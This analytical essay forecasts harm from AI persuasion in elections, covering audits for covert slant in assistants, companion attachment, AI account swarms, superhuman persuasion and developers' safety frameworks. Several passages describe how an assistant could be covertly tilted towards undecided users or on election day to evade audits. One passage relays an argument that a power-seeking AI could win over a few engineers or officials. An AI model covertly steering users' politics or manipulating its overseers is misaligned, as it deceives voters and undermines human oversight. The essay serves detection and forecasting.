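Much of the difference probably comes from the questions asked. NewsGuard asked about 15 claims that the network was promoting, and some of its questions assumed the claim was true. The later study concluded that chatbots mostly cited the network's sites when they could find little else on a subject. If so, the danger is greatest for people little has been written about, such as candidates for a local council, and voters also know least about those elections.

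Auditors can detect many kinds of tilt cheaply. Suppose an auditor asks a model matching questions about two parties, and an update raises the share of answers that favour one of them from 50% to 53%. About 4,400 answers from each version of the model would be enough to detect the change reliably, and a computer could collect them in a day. Measuring what such a small tilt does to voters would take a far more expensive study.

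Auditors normally use new accounts, so they might miss a company tilting answers only for users whose past conversations suggest that they are undecided. The company could also tilt answers only on election day, when people ask assistants about voting far more than usual. Audits also can't settle what a neutral answer would be, though they can show that answers changed after a company acquired a new owner or came under government pressure.

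Volunteers could give auditors their real conversations to compare with the answers new accounts receive. If the answers matched through several elections, it would seem unlikely that the company was secretly tilting them. If real users got answers that consistently favoured the company's interests, that would be strong evidence of tilting, even before anyone knew how many votes had changed as a result.

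### Influence that builds over months

*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's GPT-3 model, accepts that short messages from strangers rarely change anyone's politics. It argues that human evolution favoured people who could resist manipulation, so few easy tricks should be left to find. But friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than strangers do. The main limit on that kind of persuasion is the personal time it takes, and AI removes that limit.

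The essay describes two AI systems that could gain such influence. One is a companion to which a person becomes emotionally attached over months, and which affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. The other is an assistant that is reliably right about things its user can check, such as train times, so the user also trusts it about things they can't check. The author gave each a 30% chance of becoming technically possible well before AI could plan strategically over long periods, but called these numbers "very made-up".

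El-Sayed and Brown (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, similarly argue that prolonged, two-way contact gives AI persuasion a new risk profile. Such contact could also overcome the fading that makes laboratory effects look harmless because, as the essay points out, a persuader doesn't need a permanent effect if the person comes back before it wears off. Suppose one conversation a month moves someone by 5 points and half of the accumulated effect disappears before the next. The total rises to 7.5 points after the second conversation, 8.75 after the third, and eventually almost 10. This assumes that each conversation works as well as the last, which is doubtful if the assistant keeps repeating the same arguments.

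There are reasons to expect less harm. According to the essay, only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, although nearly all of them had friends and relatives with political opinions. The comparison is imperfect because people tend to choose friends who already agree with them. Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot also had very little effect, though its users had first used it only a month earlier and it argued only in passing.

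Longer studies have mostly looked at attachment. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so it may not have caused this. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues instead randomised how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users, in trials with 3,532 people. Signs of attachment to the relationship-seeking versions grew over a month. This makes the first half of the essay's argument more plausible, but it doesn't show how much political influence a company could gain from that attachment.

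An assistant could also do harm by pushing people in opposite directions. According to the essay, companies that train AI on users' approval will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their existing beliefs. If an assistant moved its left-wing users 5 points to the left and an equal number of right-wing users 5 points to the right, its average effect would be zero. To detect the change, a researcher would have to measure how far apart the two groups had moved.

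A company could test the whole argument by giving long-term memory to a random half of its users and surveying everyone for a year or more. If users with memory steadily moved towards the assistant's views or became more extreme, short experiments would be missing a serious harm. If any difference appeared in the first few weeks and then stopped growing, short experiments would capture most of it.

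### Fake crowds

Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in January 2026 about "AI swarms", large groups of AI-run accounts that coordinate. Each account could keep a consistent identity, remember past conversations, imitate the style of an online community and adjust to how people respond. Older networks of fake accounts could often be detected because their accounts posted the same text, but a swarm could write something different every time. The main danger is that people would mistake the swarm's posts for public opinion and change their own views or stay quiet.

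A persuader can sometimes succeed just by changing what people think others believe. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) gives the example of convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup, a belief that can be self-fulfilling. The general's opinion of the government need not change, so a survey about policies or candidates would miss the effect.

A swarm of a given size could distort a small discussion more than a large one. Ten fake accounts that join 40 real people who are evenly split would make one side look like a 60% majority. In a discussion among 4,000 people, the same ten accounts would raise that side's share from 50% to only 50.1%. Small forums and local groups are therefore the easiest targets, although a swarm of thousands could affect larger ones.

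Little evidence shows that fake crowds change minds. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, which covered five that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many of the operations OpenAI has reported since 2024 used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The Midas Project, an advocacy group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chip company Nvidia should be free to sell to China, but Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

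These examples overrepresent failures, because an operation has already partly failed once people recognise it as fake. The Zurich researchers who secretly posted AI comments on Reddit reported that the forum's users never voiced suspicion that AI had written them. That shows single accounts can pass as human, but the researchers were testing arguments, not simulating a crowd.

Even before AI, organisations could hire cheap labour to fake public agreement. *Risks from AI persuasion* cites estimates that workers paid by the Chinese Communist Party write about 500 million social media posts, or 0.5% of the country's total. AI would make such work cheaper for groups without a government's budget, so it may make the most difference to companies and small political movements.

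Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment on a private social network. They could vary the share of AI accounts that support a proposal, then ask the human members what they think of it and what they believe others think. Swarms would look dangerous if a modest share of fake accounts changed both answers, or made opponents of the proposal post less. The danger would be much smaller if members were wrong about what the majority thought but kept their own views and continued to argue for them.

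### Persuasion beyond the human range

Linch is mainly worried about systems that don't exist yet. Current AI persuades within the human range, Linch argues, but AI could become far more persuasive than the best humans, perhaps soon. Superhuman persuasion would then be important in many of the earliest and most likely ways for AI to take power from people. Even without a takeover, it could spread false beliefs or lock in people's preferences before they had thought them through.

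Linch's standard is an AI substantially better than the best humans at several kinds of influence, for example better than Bill Clinton at politics and better than Zhou Enlai, communist China's first premier, at diplomacy. It doesn't require hypnosis or irresistible arguments.

Experiments on voters measure average effects, so they would be poor at detecting an AI that strongly persuades a small number of people. An AI that sought power might need to win over only a few engineers or officials. Suppose it completely converted one in every thousand people it talked to, moving each by three standard deviations, and had no effect on the rest. The average effect would be 0.003 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the margin of error in the eight-week chatbot experiment.

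Tadepalli asks why nobody can find a large effect outside the laboratory if AI already persuades better than experts. One campaign in the 2026 midterms used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most 0.34% of the voters targeted. Even if they all moved by 13 points, as people did in the laboratory, the average among all targeted voters would change by only 0.04 points.

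Tadepalli also notes that the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, although Republicans had bought most of the AI adverts. This is weaker evidence, because late polls already include the effects of earlier adverts.

Tadepalli concludes that AI can win an argument but can't make people listen. Simon also thinks it is hard to get people's attention, but even harder to change a view they already hold. Linch agrees that AI persuasion has had little visible effect so far, and adds that workers in businesses that depend on persuasion have adopted AI no faster than other office workers. Programmers adopted it much faster, as one would expect in a field where AI does many tasks as well as professionals.

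Tadepalli and Linch differ over what counts as persuasion. Tadepalli focuses on the direct arguments tested in laboratories and treats getting attention as a separate obstacle. Linch also counts capturing attention, building relationships and inventing new ideologies. By that broader definition, laboratories have tested only a small part of persuasion, so a flat trend in typed debates would not rule out rapid progress elsewhere. The broader definition also makes Linch's claim harder to disprove, because there is always some form of influence that nobody has tested.

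It is hard to say how quickly training could improve the untested skills. *Risks from AI persuasion* calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, which would provide a huge amount of training data. But what people say straight after a conversation is a poor guide to what they will believe or do months later, and a company would have to wait those months to measure lasting effects. In a note on the December article, Linch says that recent evidence about AI speeding up AI research has made superhuman persuasion somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated.

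Jobs that pay by results, such as sales and fundraising, could provide an early test, because the persuader has to get attention and keep a relationship going, and success can be measured in money. If companies began replacing their best commissioned salespeople with AI, or charities found that AI recruited more long-term donors than their best fundraisers, Linch's case would become much stronger. If AI kept improving in arranged debates over several more generations of models but made little progress in these jobs, Tadepalli's explanation would become more plausible.

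## Turning the evidence into a forecast

People fear too many harms from AI persuasion for one forecast to cover them all, so a forecaster has to pick an event and estimate its probability. One such event is that a company secretly slants its popular AI assistant towards one candidate in an American presidential election, and this changes who wins. There is more direct evidence about this fear than about most, because Velez and colleagues ran a field experiment with a covertly slanted assistant.

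### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster could compare the slanted assistant with one more campaign message, with a new channel that one side controls, or with past alarms about new media. For each comparison, the table shows the implied shift in the margin between two candidates, assuming the assistant reaches 40% of voters and everyone it persuades switches from one candidate to the other.

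| Reference class | Past effect on vote share | Implied shift in margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more campaign message, general election | 0.13 points among people reached | 0.1 points |
| Campaign message on a ballot measure | 3.2 points among people reached | 2.6 points |
| New one-sided channel with many rivals (Fox News) | 0.4 to 0.7 points across whole towns | 0.8 to 1.4 points |
| Past alarms about new media | No usable base rate | None |

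The implied shift in the first two rows is the past effect multiplied by 40% and then doubled. The Fox figure only needs doubling, because DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate is already an average that includes residents who never watched. Lists of past alarms can't provide a number for the forecast, because people compiled them after deciding which alarms had been foolish.

An assistant resembles Fox News in that one company controls it and people return to it for years. In a presidential race it also resembles a campaign message, because its users already know the candidates and hear about them from many other sources. The largest broadcaster effects came where audiences had few such sources. In 2026, 8% of American adults said they were consulting a chatbot about the midterms, not far below the roughly 13% of residents whom Fox added to its weekly audience in 2000. Similar audience sizes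 don't show that the effects would be similar, because Fox's viewers all heard the same channel's political news, while chatbot users ask their own questions and use several companies' products.

For the 2028 presidential race, a reasonable split would put 70% of the weight on the campaign message, 10% on the Fox-like channel, and 20% on the field experiment, which tested an actual slanted assistant but on a policy rather than a candidate. These weights are a judgement and should change with the event. A forecast about an obscure ballot measure should rely mostly on the second row. In a country where the government controls both the news and the only permitted assistant, Russia in 1999 is a better comparison than Fox, and effects of several points become plausible.

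### Separate forecasts for capability and effect

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI's abilities by a wide margin. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts were also too low, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

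Some forecasts did better. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly the actual score of 40.7%, though forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. So there is a good case for adjusting capability forecasts upwards, but a weaker one for assuming that they are all far too low.

Todd and most other forecasters also expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and they were right. So the same people could be badly wrong about capability and right about its effects. AI persuasion has followed a similar pattern so far. The sceptics of 2023 correctly predicted small effects on elections, and models then beat champion debaters in the laboratory.

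A single forecast of "harm from AI persuasion" mixes effects measured in the laboratory with effects on votes. Someone who learns that a new model is twice as persuasive in conversation should raise the forecast for laboratory results. The forecast for votes should rise by less, because the new model's users won't bring up politics any more often than before. Tadepalli thinks comparing the two is useful beyond persuasion, because persuasion is one of the few tasks without a clear right answer on which people can check AI's test results against results in the world. So far, the test results have predicted those real-world results poorly.

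### A worked calculation

The field experiment supplies a measured number for one part of the chain from assistant to votes:

Vote shift = share of voters using the assistant × share on the side to be moved × intent-to-treat effect

The first factor is the share of voters who use the slanted assistant, assumed to be 40%. That figure is meant for a market leader and would be far too high for Claude, which 3% to 4% of American adults used in a typical week in spring 2026. The second factor is the share of voters the assistant could win over. It is 50%, because in an even race the other half already support the favoured candidate. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against each person's existing view, so their estimate applies to people who start out opposed to the chatbot's position.

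For the third factor, Velez and colleagues treated their question about a basic income of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical ballot proposal and found a shift of 1 percentage point. The calculation is then:

0.40 × 0.50 × 1 point = 0.2 points of vote share

If all the persuaded voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by 0.4 points. The 95% interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7. At the upper end, the vote share moves by about 0.7 points and the margin by 1.5. At the lower end, the slant reduces the favoured candidate's margin by 0.6 points.

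Doubling the change in vote share to get the change in margin overstates the effect. Velez and colleagues counted neutral answers as votes against basic income, so some of the 1 point came from people who had no view. They are like voters who would otherwise have stayed at home, each of whom moves the margin by one vote instead of the two that come from switching sides.

In another respect, the calculation may be too low. The covert chatbot moved opponents of basic income 0.057 standard deviations towards it, but moved supporters only 0.022 away from it. A company promoting something would be arguing only with opponents. Raising the 1 point in proportion gives a shift in margin of 0.7 points instead of 0.4. But Velez and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, and the difference may only reflect that arguments for basic income were easier to slip in than arguments against it.

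### From a policy to a candidate

Basic income is a nearly ideal subject for persuasion. Politicians rarely discuss it, and both Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, so voters can't simply follow their party. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

Earlier experiments suggest how much smaller the shift would be in a presidential race. In the studies that Kalla and Broockman combined, canvassing and phone calls late in a general election moved support by 0.58 points, which is 18% of the 3.2-point effect of campaigns on ballot measures. Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved American voters an average of 2.7 points towards the presidential candidate they opposed, which is also about 18% of the nearly 15 points by which a chatbot moved sceptics of legalising psychedelics. The close match is partly luck, since all four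 numbers have wide margins of error. Taking 18% of the 0.4 points gives a shift of about 0.07 points in a presidential race.

That figure leaves out most of the effect on voters who ask the assistant for help deciding how to vote. They were about 3% of adults in Pew's 2026 survey. If they all used the slanted assistant, half of them favored the other side, and 4 in every 100 of that half switched, as in Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the vote share would move by 0.03 × 0.50 × 4 = 0.06 points and the margin by 0.12. This small group could therefore move the margin more than everyone the assistant tried to persuade in passing. Together, the two effects would move it by about 0.2 points.

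The second route is less certain than the first because no field experiment has tested how much a slanted answer sways people who ask for neutral help. The number of people who ask could also grow quickly.

### How often elections are that close

The tipping-point state in a US presidential election is the one whose loss would have cost the winner an electoral college majority if the whole country had swung steadily towards the loser. In the 20 elections from 1948 to 2024, the margin in that state was below 0.4 percentage points once, in Florida in 2000. It was below 1.5 points five times, in 1948, 1960, 2000, 2016 and 2020.

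Those frequencies are 5% and 25%, but 20 elections is a small sample, and the true frequency of margins below 1.5 points could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. If the five close races were spread evenly between 0 and 1.5 points, about 17% of elections would fall within each point of margin, a rate that is easier to apply to small shifts than a frequency based on one election.

The company might also back the candidate who was going to win anyway. If it is equally likely to back either one, its slant could change the winner in only half of the elections that are close enough.

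All the pieces are now available for a probability:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected shift in margin | 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.1 | 0.22 points |
| Chance that the election is that close | 0.22 × 17% | 3.7% |
| Chance that the slant changes the winner | 3.7% ÷ 2 | 1.8% |
| Chance that the company attempts it | Assumed | 5% |
| Chance of the whole event | 1.8% × 5% | 0.09% |

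The first row applies the weights chosen earlier to the shifts of 0.1 points for a campaign message, 0.2 points for the field experiment after the adjustments for a candidate, and 1.1 points for a channel like Fox. The result is a probability of about 1 in 1,100 for a given presidential election.

This forecast covers one company, one method and one office. The answer is very different if the question is whether a slanted assistant could change any federal race. In 2024 the Democrat Adam Gray won a House seat in California by 187 votes, and the Republican Mariannette Miller-Meeks kept hers in Iowa by 799. A shift of 0.22 points in every district would have changed at least one seat whichever party it favoured. So if a company slanted a widely used assistant towards one party everywhere, it would quite probably change the result of some race, though nobody could show afterwards which one.

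Referendums combine close results with voters who are easier to move. In October 2024, Moldova voted by a margin of about 0.7 points to write the goal of joining the European Union into its constitution. The undiscounted figure of 0.4 points fits that vote better than the presidential figure does, although Moldovans had heard a great deal about the EU and were deeply divided over it.

### Which input matters most

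The next table changes one input of the worked calculation at a time and keeps the others at their starting values. When all the inputs are at their starting values, the calculation gives a shift in margin of 0.4 points.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Shift in margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voters who use the assistant | 40% | 4% to 60% | 0.04 to 0.6 points |
| Voters on the side to be moved | 50% | 40% to 60% | 0.3 to 0.5 points |
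| Intent-to-treat effect | 1 point | 0 to 3.7 points | 0 to 1.5 points |
| Effect on candidates relative to policies | 100% | 4% to 100% | 0.02 to 0.4 points |

The intent-to-treat effect has the widest range, and most of that range is statistical noise that a larger experiment could remove. To detect a 1-point effect reliably, researchers would need about 37,000 participants instead of the 2,566 who completed the final survey. The split between the two sides hardly matters, because it is near 50% in any close race.

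The formula gives a larger effect for an assistant that argues openly with every user. In the same experiment, the open conversation moved opinion by 21 points, which the formula converts to 8.4 points of margin. That is more than the deciding margin in six of the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024. A company could not achieve this effect in practice, because it can't make users sit through the argument, and many would notice and leave. Velez and colleagues also generated replies to their users' opening messages under both sets of instructions and scored them with a model that predicts what users like. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open ones, so a company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to stick to the weaker, covert method.

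The chance that a company tries at all affects the final probability more than any other input, and it has the least evidence behind it. If that chance is 1% instead of 5%, the probability of a changed winner falls to about 1 in 5,500, and if it is 30%, the probability rises to about 1 in 180. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the campaign message to the Fox-like channel would raise the probability by less than half. AI persuasion researchers have focused far more on how well chatbots argue than on who might instruct them to, which is understandable because only the first question suits an experiment.

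### Indicators

An indicator is useful if it changes before the harm occurs and would change differently if the harm were not coming. Each of the six indicators below corresponds to a part of the calculation. The thresholds are judgements about which changes would be too large to ignore.

| Indicator | Source | Value in late 2026 | Change that should raise the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
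| Election conversations per user | AI companies' usage reports | About 1 per campaign | 5 or more |
| Reliance on one assistant | Pew surveys | 8% of US adults used any chatbot for midterm information | 20%, mostly through one company and without checking elsewhere |
| Slant | Repeated audits with matched questions | No agreed measure | A 3-point move towards one party after an update |
| Laboratory-to-field ratio | Velez and colleagues | 9% | Above 30% in a second experiment |
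| Persistence | Hackenburg and colleagues | 14% of the effect left after ten months | Above 50% |
| Campaign spending on persuasive chatbots | Campaign finance records | No public total | $50 million in one election cycle |

The first value is based on Anthropic's finding that 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and on the assumption that an average user has 200 conversations during a campaign. Velez and colleagues found a similar share on their own platform, where about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms. Companies could publish the actual number of such conversations per user, and the proportion of users who have any, because an average of five might come from a few enthusiasts who talk about little else.

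Forecasters also need to know how many voters rely on one assistant without checking its answers elsewhere, and Pew's 8% is only a proxy for that. One more survey question would measure it directly. Reliance matters more than it appears to in the worked calculation, because it determines whether the assistant resembles a campaign message or a new channel. If a fifth of adults got most of their political information from one company's assistant, the Fox-like class would deserve much more than 10% of the weight.

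A sudden change in slant matters more than its level, because audits can't settle what a neutral answer is. If slant jumps just after a new owner takes over, or if real users get different answers than test accounts do, that should raise the probability of a deliberate attempt well above 5%.

The laboratory-to-field ratio comes from a single experiment with a deliberately restrained chatbot. A second study that found a ratio of 30% would roughly triple the estimated covert effect. It would also justify giving less weight to experiments on campaign messages, because two field experiments on assistants are better evidence about assistants than experiments on leaflets, however many there are. How long the effect lasts determines how early a campaign or company can start. On current estimates, most of the effect of a conversation in January would be gone by November.

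Campaign spending is the hardest to observe. American campaigns report whom they paid, but a payment to a consultancy rarely shows whether the money bought a chatbot, a mailing list or an advert. Chen and colleagues estimate that $50 million would change between 700,000 and 1 million opinions, though they assumed that people who answer an advert are as easy to persuade as participants in a survey experiment. It is hard to tell from spending alone how many people a campaign's chatbot talked to, so reply rates would help.

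### Why counts, views and spending totals are weak indicators

News reports about AI and elections most often cite the number of deepfakes, the number of views or the money spent on AI adverts. All of these will go up as AI tools get cheaper and better, whether or not anyone's vote changes, so an increase is only weak evidence of harm.

A count of deepfakes doesn't measure how many people saw each one, and it rises when researchers look harder. Views are a better measure, but a small group of users can account for most of them, as happened with views of posts from Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016.

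Spending on AI adverts rose hugely between 2024 and 2026, but this should barely have affected a forecast of how many votes would change, because most of that money would probably have bought conventional adverts otherwise. Total spending on persuasive chatbots would be more informative, since it would show how much campaigns were paying for conversations.

Low view counts are more useful to a forecaster than high ones because they set a ceiling on the effect. If only 2% of voters saw any AI-generated political content, it can't have changed the votes of more than 2%, however persuasive it was. But view counts leave out private messages and chatbot conversations, so the true ceiling could be higher.

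### How AI developers treat persuasion

Leading AI developers publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the steps the company will take if a model acquires them. The developers disagree about whether to include persuasion.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion when the company stopped evaluating them for it. Those ratings were weak evidence. As Chen and colleagues point out, OpenAI rated its o1 model mainly by asking people how persuasive its messages seemed, and such impressions rarely match how much messages change minds.

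In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limited the framework to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI kept biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself in the framework. It would instead address persuasion through a rule restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, its investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. Shyam Krishna, a policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

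OpenAI didn't explain in that announcement which of the five criteria persuasion fails. The last is the most likely, since opinions change slowly and most of the change measured in experiments fades. But a changed election result is much harder to undo. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It has also since revised the Model Spec, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

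Google, by contrast, added a threshold. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, adds that Google measures the increase in risk against a world without generative AI and still labels this level exploratory. The framework's April 2026 edition also recommends stronger security against theft, by outsiders or employees, for models that reach this level.

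Google DeepMind tests for manipulation by comparing people who talk with a model explicitly instructed to steer them, people who talk with a model without explicit instructions to do so, and people who get no AI. It measures both whether the model changes minds and how readily it manipulates. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses a new model for harmful manipulation and includes testing by outsiders. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and weapons but none on manipulation.

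European rules may push other companies towards Google's approach. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework based mainly on a draft of the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

An announcement that a model has crossed Google's threshold would be evidence about capability. It would justify a higher estimate of how many people accept a message once they are in a conversation, but not of how many people have the conversation. Google also classes manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning harm by people who misuse its models. In the worked example, however, the company slants its own assistant, which a threshold for dangerous capability does little to prevent.

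### Three questions that forecasters could score

Good forecast questions on AI persuasion would cover reach, effect and intent separately. Each needs a deadline, a named source and a rule for resolving the question if the source publishes nothing. The draft questions below concern the American presidential election of 7 November 2028.

1. *Will at least 20% of American adults say they have used an AI chatbot to get information about the 2028 election?* The answer comes from the first Pew Research Center report on the subject whose interviews took place between 1 September and 7 November 2028. It counts the published figure for all adults, rounded as Pew rounds it. If Pew publishes no such figure by 31 January 2029, the question is void.

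2. *Will a field experiment find that a slanted assistant changes candidate preference by at least 0.1 standard deviations?* A study counts if its authors publish it by 31 December 2028, assign at least 2,000 people at random, let them use the assistant for at least four weeks on subjects of their own choosing, and measure preferences at least a day after the last conversation. The answer is yes if the intent-to-treat effect is 0.1 or more and its 95% interval excludes zero. If several studies qualify, the largest decides. If none does, the question is void.

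3. *Will credible evidence emerge that the company behind the most-used assistant in the United States deliberately slanted it towards a presidential candidate?* The slant must have been in place at some point in the year before the vote. The answer is yes if, by 30 June 2029, the company admits it, or a court or regulator finds that it happened. Pew's latest survey before the election decides which assistant is the most used. A slant that one employee introduced without permission doesn't count.

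The rule about void questions matters most in the second draft. If a missing study counted as a "no", a forecaster could score well by predicting that the research wouldn't be funded. With the rule, a "no" means that somebody looked for a large effect and didn't find one. The covert effect on views of basic income was a third of the threshold, and views of candidates are harder to change than views of policies, so a forecast of about 5% seems right if a study appears.

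On the first question, use would have to grow two and a half times from its 2026 level of 8%. Presidential elections attract more interest than midterms, and chatbot use can grow a lot in two years, so the forecast should probably be somewhat above 50%.

The third forecast has to be consistent with the one for a changed winner. Someone who gives the attempt a 5% chance, and thinks an attempt would come to light in this way 60% of the time, should answer 3%. Excluding lone employees would have ruled out Grok's unprompted comments about South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change. Testing a draft question on a past case like that is an easy way to find the kind of disputes that made some of the earlier deepfake markets so hard to settle.
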